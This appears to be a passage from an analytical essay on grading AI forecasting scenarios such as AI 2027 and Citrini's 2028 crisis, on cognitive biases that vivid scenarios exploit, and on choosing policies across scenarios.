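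Metaculus (2023) asked forecasters when the first "weakly general" AI system would arrive if China had a frontier AI lab before 2026, and if it did not. Forecasting closed at the end of 2025, when the deadline for the condition passed. Only the forecast for the branch that occurred can be scored, because nobody can observe the other one. Even that forecast can't be scored until weakly general AI arrives, and the scheduled resolution date is 1 January 2200. An organiser who wants an answer sooner can choose a condition and an outcome that will both be settled soon.

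In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using clusters of questions to connect scenarios to forecasts. Planners would first write several contrasting scenarios, then work out short-term questions whose answers would together show which scenario the world was moving towards, since no single answer could settle this. The scenarios help planners think of questions that forecasters might overlook, and the forecasts help planners decide which scenario deserves more attention.

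An invented cluster for the end of 2027 might compare a future in which AI greatly accelerates AI research with one in which it doesn't:

| Question | Chance of "yes" if research accelerates | Chance of "yes" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Has an outside auditor found that AI makes a leading company's research three times as fast? | 70% | 10% |
| Has a leading company cut its number of research engineers? | 40% | 10% |
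| Has a model passed 95% on a popular coding benchmark? | 95% | 85% |

Suppose a planner initially gives acceleration a 20% chance. If all three answers are "yes" and the questions are independent within each future, they multiply the odds by 7 × 4 × 1.1, or about 31, and the chance rises to 89%. If only the benchmark answer is "yes", the chance falls to 6%. The questions are probably not independent, because a company that relies on AI for its research needs fewer engineers, so 89% is too high.

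The benchmark question is the easiest to resolve but contributes almost nothing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains why this can happen with real forecasts. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can also expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. To find out which of them is right, a forecaster should ask about work outside the benchmarks.

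### Questions written for published scenarios

Two months after the scenario was published, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions about it, covering AI capabilities, the international race and government oversight. AI Futures Project helped with the questions, and the announcement invited readers to suggest more. The series had 16 questions in July 2026. It is separate from Metaculus's general questions about AGI, such as the one on weakly general AI, for which forecasters' median date that summer was June 2028.

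Traders have priced some of the scenario's earlier claims. In February 2026, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The leading company has $45 billion in revenue in 2026 | 70% |
| The mainstream narrative shifts | 65% |
| AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree | 48% |
| A public model trained with 10^27 calculations exists by the end of 2025 | 28% |
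| The Chinese government nationalises AI research | 9% |

The low figure for China matters most to the scenario, because the arms race in the story depends partly on China bringing its AI research together.

A prediction can be scored only if people can find out what happened by its deadline. The claim about 10^27 calculations was still unresolved in February, after its deadline had passed, because AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no training run had used substantially more computing than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but said they were extremely uncertain.

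Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* also has Metaculus questions, based on milestones in its Tool AI and d/acc futures. The Institute offered $5,000, shared among the eight people who wrote the most insightful comments on the questions. The competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030. Rewarding comments let the Institute choose winners within months, and comments can show which step of a scenario people doubt. But a well-argued comment may come with a bad forecast, and it will take years to find out.

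An earlier project by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, also called AI Pathways, held a workshop on four scenarios set in 2030. Mixed teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters turned the scenarios into questions and answered them. About 20 people took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. The organisers warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative.

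### What the bets reveal

AI Futures Project has announced two bets connected with AI 2027. In one, the researcher Jan Kulveit bets that AI 2027 will be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. If AI 2027 has been at least as accurate by April 2028, the project gets $800. Otherwise, Kulveit gets $100.

If *p* is the chance that the project wins, its expected profit is 800*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars. This is zero when *p* is 100/900, or about 11%. So the project should accept if it believes its chance is above 11%, and Kulveit should accept if he believes it is below. Their acceptance doesn't show how far their estimates are from 11%. At 30%, for example, the project would expect to make $170. In its announcement, AI Futures Project joked that it was giving money away to Kulveit, which would be true only if its chance of winning were below 11%.

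The bet has no formula for scoring accuracy. The judges will be some subset of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Tetlock, the researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems at the time. They will have to decide whether a correct prediction about revenue makes up for a wrong one about a war, so the odds partly reflect guesses about how the judges will decide.

The AI 2027 team's even $100 bet with Diego Basch that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028 breaks even if the probability is 50%. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030 when the team published AI 2027, so by his own forecast he should have expected to lose. Readers can't infer each member's beliefs from a team bet, and the stakes are small enough that either side might accept slightly bad odds for the publicity.

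### How What 2026 Looks Like did

The outside grader read Kokotajlo's accounts of 2022, 2023 and 2024 and noted everything that could reasonably count as a prediction:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The share of predictions marked correct in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Readers should expect such a decline when each year of a story depends on the one before. (The last two totals in the evaluation are 8 and 6, but the rows add up to 9 and 7.)

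Kokotajlo wrote before ChatGPT existed, and some of his predictions were impressive. He said that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover their training costs within about a year, that the models of 2024 would not be much bigger than those of 2023, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations. As evidence for the last prediction, the grader first cited a model trained with less than a tenth of that amount, then corrected the source after a reader suggested a model trained with 3 × 10^25.

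Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 because chatbots had already found most of their users. He also expected many new chip factories to end the chip shortage. Seven had opened by 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The grader thought he did better on technology than on its effects on society, and generally underestimated what AI would be able to do. Asked what he would change, Kokotajlo said he would put less emphasis on AI playing video games.

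The grader gave each prediction 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, then multiplied the two. The post gives the average correctness as 1.43, though the figures in its table average 1.34. An earlier report by the research group Arb gave the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82. Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, so the comparison favours Kokotajlo.

Multiplying by difficulty stops a forecaster from winning with obvious predictions, but it also gives a near miss on a very difficult prediction 5 points (1 × 5) and a correct prediction that most experts shared only 4 (2 × 2). A wrong prediction gets 0 whether it was reasonable or absurd. Probabilities would have avoided this, but Kokotajlo didn't attach any to most of the story.

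The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on one person's intuition. That person changed several scores after discussing them with Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, though Lifland didn't check every score or endorse them all. A stronger evaluation would have two or three outsiders score the same list separately and report how often they disagreed.

### How AI 2027's first year did

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 to see how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and a pace of 0.5 means half as fast.

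For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that valuation only by October. Two months of the story therefore took about six, a pace of one third. For a benchmark, a grader can instead compare the actual gain with the predicted one. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted gain. Both calculations are rough, and the results depend on which months and starting values the grader chooses.

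Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions and got between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as about 65%. The individual predictions had a higher median, 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want one subject to dominate. They are more uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing. That is a sensible reason to average by category, but graders should ideally choose the weights before they know the results.

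The predictions' accuracy varied widely by category. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Outside forecasters in a separate survey about 2025 made a larger error on revenue, underestimating AI companies' combined total by about half, but they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw only the published curve, so a strict grader would use 0.66.

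The prediction for the speed-up of AI research scored lowest, at 17%. When AI Futures Project published the scenario, METR had not yet released its experiment in which open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project told a reader that it later lowered its estimate for early 2025, and that it had come to think the speed-up in late 2025 was roughly what it had assumed for the beginning of the year. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said that the low score came mainly from this revision, and less from slower growth than predicted.

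That result already looks dated. In AI 2027, research goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the figures from METR's investigation at Anthropic implied a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. These figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they are much closer than the earlier grade suggested.

Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 also held up. AI agents that operate a computer existed but did not attract many users, while coding agents became very popular. The clearest error was about competition. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead, but the authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months. They also admitted that some predictions were easy. For example, AI companies were already giving their models written rules of behaviour when the scenario came out.

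### From a pace to a date

To convert a pace into a date, take the time between the start of the scenario and a milestone, divide it by the pace, and count forward from the start. The grading post doesn't give a starting date, but its results fit the publication date of April 2025. The scenario's takeoff runs from January 2027, 21 months after publication, to the end of that year, 33 months after it:

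| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The last row matches the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo gave, late 2027 and mid-2029. Counting from January 2025 would move the start of takeoff only slightly, to early 2028. At their later estimate of about 75%, superintelligence comes about six months earlier.

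The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff at AI companies to grow more slowly, and when they allowed for this in the AI Futures Model, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But AI can also speed up its own development, which has the opposite effect. The scenario has a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, that would move to November 2028, and at 75% it would move to May 2028. By November 2026 all of the project's forecasters expected it in 2027, earlier than a planner would have predicted by stretching the scenario to fit its first year.

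### Easy predictions and important ones

The claims that can be checked first are usually the least important. By the end of 2025, readers could check AI 2027's revenue figures, but not whether Agent-4 would deceive its developers or whether governments would lose control. A reader commenting on the grading pointed out that claims about alignment are hard to grade at all, because a model that seems aligned may not be.

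Getting many easy predictions right is weak evidence for the difficult ones. Suppose someone thinks AI 2027 and a rival scenario are equally likely. Then ten independent claims come true, each of which had a 90% chance under AI 2027 and an 85% chance under the rival. The chance of AI 2027 would rise only from 50% to 64%. A single claim with a 60% chance under AI 2027 and a 10% chance under the rival would raise it from 50% to 86% if it came true.

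A scenario can also get details right for the wrong reasons. In AI 2027, improvements in the leading company's AI both raise its revenue and speed up its research. In 2025, revenue ran ahead of the scenario, but the estimated research speed-up fell behind it. Customers were paying to use AI for their own work, which didn't require it to be much good at designing experiments. Someone who had watched only revenue would have concluded that the whole scenario was on schedule.

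A forecaster can test a causal claim by writing questions about the connection between two events. For example, much of AI 2027 depends on OpenBrain using its best models internally for months before the public sees anything comparable. One reader of the grading estimated that the delay in early 2026 was only about a month. A useful conditional question would be, "If AI makes research at a leading company at least three times as fast, will that company keep its best model to itself for at least four months?" If the answer is no, competitors and governments will see the new capabilities much sooner than they do in the story, even if every milestone arrives on the predicted date.

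## How a vivid scenario changes beliefs and events

People may act on a scenario years before anyone can judge its accuracy. How much they should believe it depends partly on how many steps it has and how likely each one is. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely if the previous steps happen, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full. Each step would have to be about 93% likely for the whole scenario to have an even chance.

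An eleventh step at 80% would lower the probability below 9%. Yet readers may find the longer story more convincing, because the new step explains why something else happened.

The 11% is the chance that everything happens as written, and the ending can be much more likely. Suppose a story in which spies pose as contractors and steal an AI model has an 11% chance of happening, and all other ways of stealing it add another 20%. The chance of a theft is then 31%. If a reader proves that the contractor story is impossible, the chance of a theft is still more than 20%.

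### Experiments with a single story

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) named the mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. A conjunction is two things both being true, which can never be more probable than either one on its own. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice. When asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

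Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in forecasts. In 1982 they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul about events in 1983. Some analysts judged an event alone, while others judged it together with a possible cause. Students answered a similar question about a flood. These are the geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers affect less:

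| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |

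Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position, because they see the detailed story without the bare claim. The extra detail may also have reminded some analysts about Poland. They could then reasonably raise their estimate of a break in relations, as long as they raised it for a break from any cause. So the 0.14% may have been too low, rather than the 0.47% too high.

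People also make the mistake when they can see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final. Seventy-two percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In another test, about a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When people were asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. Someone who wants a sensible estimate of a scenario's likelihood could therefore ask, "In how many of 100 possible futures would this happen?"

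Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. People who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory, though the exercise provided no evidence about how anyone would vote.

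The effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) described an invented illness to students. Those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and tiredness, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. If the same is true of AI scenarios, vivid storytelling will make mass layoffs seem more likely than it will a machine with hidden goals, whatever their real odds.

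Imagining a scenario can also change what people do. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) report that about 20% of Arizona householders who heard about the benefits of cable television later subscribed, compared with 47% of those who had imagined themselves enjoying it. This is good evidence about a small household purchase, but the effect could be much weaker for a minister deciding on AI policy, who has advisers, opponents and a budget.

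### Experiments with several stories

Considering many scenarios can also lead people to assign them too much total probability. In exercises that Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), participants judged possible futures for Canada and Japan, first as broad outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying, and then as more specific ways each could happen. Only one of the futures could come true, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but the total rose above one as participants considered the more specific possibilities. The effect was stronger among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but they could see some merit in every story.

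Suppose someone gives four mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 brings the total to 100% and gives about 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. But if the most exciting story received most of the extra probability, its share is still too large.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges within which they expected uncertain quantities to fall, then asked again after they had worked with several scenarios. Their ranges were generally wider the second time. That is usually an improvement, because people tend to set their ranges too narrow and miss the true value more often than they expect.

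These results are compatible because considering several scenarios makes unusual outcomes seem more possible, which helps someone who was too sure of one outcome but can mislead someone who was already weighing every possibility appropriately. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who explained how one outcome could happen tended to think it more likely. Explaining another plausible outcome as well reduced this bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first.

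| Research | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | One event, with or without added detail | The detailed version seemed more likely |
| Carroll | One imagined outcome | That outcome seemed more likely |
| Sherman and colleagues | One imagined illness | Easy images raised its apparent probability, and difficult ones lowered it |
| Tetlock | Many exclusive futures | The probabilities added up to more than one |
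| Schoemaker | Several scenarios | Ranges became wider |
| Hirt and Markman | One or two explained outcomes | A plausible second outcome reduced the bias |

None of these experiments used anything like AI 2027, which readers can spend hours on and has notes explaining its authors' doubts. The notes might weaken the effect of a vivid story, or strengthen it by giving the story more authority.

### One path among many

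Some AI forecasters refuse to write scenarios because they think a single path would make them seem much more certain than they are. They see the future as a wide spread of possibilities that gets harder to map the further ahead they look. This is a fair objection to AI 2027, whose authors didn't expect most of its details to come true. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview by Collier (2026), Kokotajlo says that he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* by making his best guess at what would follow each year, without being confident that everything in it would happen.

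Scenario writers reply that vague claims hide mistakes. "AI will become very persuasive" could mean many things, but a story has to show whom the AI persuades, and of what, which makes weak steps easier for critics to find. After AI 2027 came out, the forecaster Nate Silver said on his podcast that good poker players can avoid being manipulated. His co-host Maria Konnikova, a fellow poker player, answered that this is easier in poker, where you know that everyone is against you, than in life, where you also need allies. The AI Futures Project responded that it had tried not to let the story depend much on manipulation, and that its overall forecast would be the same without it.

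Concrete detail lets critics test only what is in the story, though. It doesn't show how many other futures are possible or how likely they are. A writer can address this by publishing a probability distribution beside the story, as AI 2027's supplements do for its dates, but few readers will remember a distribution as well as they remember a plot.

### How a scenario changes what it describes

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the behaviour it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) gives the example of a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

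The same can happen with technology. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growth of computing power on chips. The semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies and investors plan together. Gordon Moore called the law more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Sarma and colleagues argue that AGI forecasts could similarly help coordinate safety research and regulation, but that optimistic forecasts also attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development.

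A scenario can start a race in the same way. Suppose two governments would prefer not to race, but each will if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to. Both start at 40%. Then officials in both capitals read a convincing story in which the two countries race, and their estimates rise to 55%, even though the technology hasn't changed. Each government now starts a crash programme and sees the other's programme as proof that the story was right.

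A scenario can also make the event it predicts less likely. An AI company might read about the theft of Agent-2, isolate its most important servers and prevent a real theft. The prediction would then score badly because it had been useful. To allow for this, the author could give two probabilities in advance, for instance a 40% chance of a theft if the company's security stays the same and 10% if it improves. The author shouldn't get credit for prevention without evidence, though, or every failed prediction could count as a success. A company memo that cites the scenario as a reason for the new security would be reasonable evidence.

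### AI 2027's readers

The AI Futures Project reported that 166,000 people watched an interview about AI 2027 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast within the first few weeks. Team members spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and appeared on programmes as different as the New York Times' *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's show. People also discussed the scenario on Chinese news sites, forums and video platforms.

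These numbers come from the project itself and show that many people came across AI 2027, not that it persuaded them. Some readers already agreed with it. One thanked the authors for describing what he had been thinking for two years and said he had shared the scenario with a lot of people, which may have changed some of their minds.

The most powerful person known to have read AI 2027 is the American vice president, JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in a 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether America might pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI 2027 describes a race with China that leads to human extinction, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were not recommending anything. Some readers still took it mainly as a warning about China. Vance's answer fits that reading, but he may have held the same view before he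 read AI 2027.

To show that a scenario changed a decision, someone would need better evidence than this:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Website visits and podcast views | People came across the scenario |
| An official mentions having read it | It reached someone with power |
| The official's estimates from before and after reading | It may have changed a belief |
| A plan that changed after the reading, with a record of why | It may have changed a decision |

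Most of the public evidence about AI 2027 in government belongs in the first two rows. Congressional staff have also played the four-hour tabletop exercise, which takes more commitment than opening a website but doesn't amount to a change in policy.

### Citrini's crisis of 2028

A scenario about jobs gives stronger evidence that scenarios affect behaviour, since investors can act on a story within minutes. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and the technology executive Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says the aim was to model a relatively neglected possibility.

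In the story, companies replace white-collar workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies can't repay their debts because their customers now build their own programs. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

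On the Monday after publication, the real S&P 500 fell 1.04%, and NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that the Dow Jones index had fallen 1.66%, its largest one-day drop in about a month. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the fall as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Shares in Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and Visa, which the essay mentions, also fell. Citi's Heath Terry said investors had so few firm convictions about AI that a doomsday scenario was enough to make some of them sell.

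Several other things happened around the same time. President Trump had just announced a higher global tariff after losing a case in the Supreme Court. CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* explained that day's fall without mentioning Citrini, although an analyst it quoted blamed the fall mainly on fears about AI. IBM fell by 13%, which *Stock Market Update* attributed to news that Anthropic's Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that IBM's customers still use. The lender Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before, which hurt other asset managers.

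The best evidence of an effect comes from the share prices of payment companies. American Express fell by 7.2%, which *Stock Market Update* attributed to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, the same way the crisis spreads in the essay. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* cites a CNBC report that traders named the essay as one reason for the falls in American Express and Mastercard.

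Most of the decline in software shares came before the essay. *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Reuters, 2026) reported on the Tuesday that an index of American software companies was already down 24% for the year. The S&P 500 rose 0.8% that day, recovering about three quarters of Monday's loss, according to *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (Rennison, 2026).

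The size of the fall gives a rough limit on how much investors as a whole believed the story. If they thought the crisis would reduce the index by 38%, and the essay caused the entire 1.04% fall, it would have raised their estimate of the crisis's probability by at most about 2.7 percentage points (1.04 ÷ 38). After Tuesday's recovery, the rise would be less than one point. This estimate ignores milder versions of the crisis and the delay before it, but it suggests that the essay moved some companies' shares much more than it changed the market's view of the economy.

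Economists usually test such claims with an event study, which compares a company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an exploratory event study of the three days around 24 February. The largest falls were among companies whose revenue depends most directly on old technology that AI could modernise. But the test wasn't about Citrini, and the three days include the Monday after the essay came out, so it can't separate the essay's effect from that of Anthropic's announcements. A better test would compare, hour by hour, the share prices of companies named in the essay with those of similar companies it left out.

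Critics could also attack particular steps in the essay. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. It argued that replacing workers so quickly would raise the price of computing until people became cheaper again, and that the owners of AI would spend or invest their profits. The last point is a strong objection to a story in which demand collapses, but a weaker one to a future in which output grows and wages don't, as happened in Britain during the early Industrial Revolution. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this precedent with Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, who had leaned towards Citadel's side but argued that a more nuanced case could support Citrini's scenario. Shah told Bloomberg that software companies wouldn't disappear overnight, and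 that he had wanted to "galvanize folks a little bit".

Officials also responded, mostly to disagree. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the essay science fiction. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, hadn't read it closely but said he didn't expect AI to cause a rapid rise in unemployment. The essay probably led some investors to sell shares, at least for a day, but nothing in the officials' comments suggests that it changed economic policy.

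### How to publish and read a scenario

Citrini wrote in the preface that the essay was not a prediction, but gave no probability. An author should state one outside the story, where the plot can't make it seem larger. "We think there is a 5% chance of unemployment above 10% by June 2028, from any cause" would have been more useful than a disclaimer. It would also have separated the chance of high unemployment from the much lower chance that it happens the way the story describes.

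Authors should publish at least two stories, and each has to be believable, because in Hirt and Markman's research the bias shrank only when people found the other outcome plausible. A good second story for Citrini's essay would have been a 2028 in which companies adopt AI just as quickly but hire more people as their costs fall. The two stories should be about equally long and detailed, or readers will probably favour the more vivid one. Anyone who presents more than two should ask for all the probabilities together and check that those of mutually exclusive futures add up to no more than 100%.

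Readers should write down an estimate before reading a scenario. Suppose 30 officials privately estimate the chance that a foreign government will steal a leading AI model by the end of 2028, and the average is 25%. After they read a story about a theft, the average rises to 45%. After they read a second story, in which the theft fails, it falls to 32%. Without the first estimates, the organiser would have known only that the officials thought the chance was about a third, and might have concluded that they learned this from the stories.

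The organiser can then ask each official which fact changed their estimate. Someone who learned that hundreds of employees can copy the model has a good reason to keep the higher number, but someone who remembers only the scene in which the spies escape should probably return to their first estimate. If there is time, half the group should read the theft story first and the other half second, since the order may matter. The organiser should also ask for the estimates again a month later, when some of the excitement will have worn off but before the officials decide how much to spend on security.

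## Using scenarios and forecasts to prepare

Vipul Naik argued in 2014 that scenarios would be more useful than forecasts for AI. A forecast of AI progress combines uncertainty about both hardware and software, and even Moore's Law, the steadiest trend available, seemed close to its end. Writing a detailed scenario would also make experts work out how one development affected another, although Naik admitted that some might become too absorbed in an imaginary world.

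He also pointed out that planners in fields such as climate, energy and land use rely more on scenarios the further ahead they look. He conceded that this might partly be because people are afraid of making a wrong forecast. To look far ahead, he suggested writing scenarios for the next 10 to 15 years and then a new set for what could follow each one. Four scenarios at each stage would produce 64 paths after three stages, though some would merge.

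Naik saw some value in numerical forecasts. He wanted experts to record them for the near future, because they could learn from their mistakes. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than experts did when he wrote, so by his reasoning forecasts have become more useful. One commenter asked him how he planned to use what he learned and whether it would change anything he did.

In a RAND report reviewing AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues argue that officials should use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a particular date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and officials should likewise look for AI futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences and haven't been adequately prepared for. Agreeing on a forecast wouldn't settle what to do about them, because a government official and a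 venture capitalist could still weigh security against innovation differently.

The report separates policies that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that are worthwhile only on some. Technical experts and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Immediate, strict safety rules make sense only if it arrives soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their timeline assumptions openly and review them as evidence comes in.

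Language models wrote most of the report's text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team revised the drafts repeatedly, removing outdated claims and references to papers that didn't exist, and each co-author checked every reference. The use of models matters less for the report's advice, which readers can judge by its reasoning, than for its summaries of other people's research. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose products are the subject of the debate. Sarma and colleagues saw no consistent bias in the errors but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots.

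### Choosing policies on a limited budget

The usual argument for preparing early is that if advanced AI arrives soon and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, the government will only have trained experts and built test facilities earlier than necessary. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, concludes that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth the cost.

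That argument can't help a minister choose between two policies that both pass the test. Preparing too early also has drawbacks. As Sarma and colleagues point out, money spent on speculative futures can't be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups or restrict AI that defends computer networks. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they are spread across many people, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

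Here is an invented example. A government can afford one of three policies: retraining workers, protecting AI companies and infrastructure from attack, or hiring experts who can test AI systems. The table gives the net benefit of each in four scenarios, in millions of pounds:

| Policy | Slow progress | Growth with jobs | Mass layoffs | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 20 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
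| Security | 10 | 20 | 30 | 200 |
| Experts | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Retraining is worth nothing in the take-off scenario because AI can do the new jobs too.

The government could choose the policy with the best worst case. Or it could choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a policy delivers in a scenario and what the best policy for that scenario would have delivered. For example, if the government chooses retraining and take-off happens, its regret is £200 million.

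To calculate expected values, it needs probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives the four scenarios 30%, 35%, 30% and 5%, in the order of the table, and another gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%:

| Test | Retraining | Security | Experts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 10 | 30 | Experts |
| Greatest regret | 200 | 70 | 160 | Security |
| Expected value, 5% chance of take-off | 57 | 29 | 40 | Retraining |
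| Expected value, 40% chance of take-off | 44 | 94 | 42 | Security |

Each policy wins at least one test, so "use the scenarios" isn't enough of an instruction.

The two tests that don't need probabilities have their own problems. Regret depends on which policies are on the list. When security is on it, the greatest regret is 160 for experts and 200 for retraining, so experts look better. Without security, the figures are 50 and 40, and retraining looks better, although neither policy has changed. The worst-case test favours experts, but if the other three scenarios keep the relative probabilities the first forecaster gave them, experts never have the highest expected value, however likely take-off is. A government that chose experts would then give up at least £10 million in expected benefit. It might accept that loss to avoid a very poor result, but it should know how large the loss is.

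The probabilities don't have to be precise. On the same proportions, retraining and security have equal expected values when the chance of take-off is one in six, or about 17%. The government can fund retraining without a more precise estimate if reasonable estimates range from 2% to 10%, but a better forecast is worth paying for if they range from 5% to 40%. At one in six, each policy is worth £50 million on average, while a government that knew in advance whether take-off was coming could choose the better policy and expect about £83 million. The information is therefore worth up to £33 million, as long as waiting for it costs nothing.

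The government doesn't need probabilities when one policy is best in every scenario. Suppose the security programme also protected hospitals and banks from ordinary criminals, which added £75 million to its benefit in every scenario. It would then be the best policy in all four. Looking for such side benefits may be a better use of an official's time than another survey about AGI.

### Triggers for changing course

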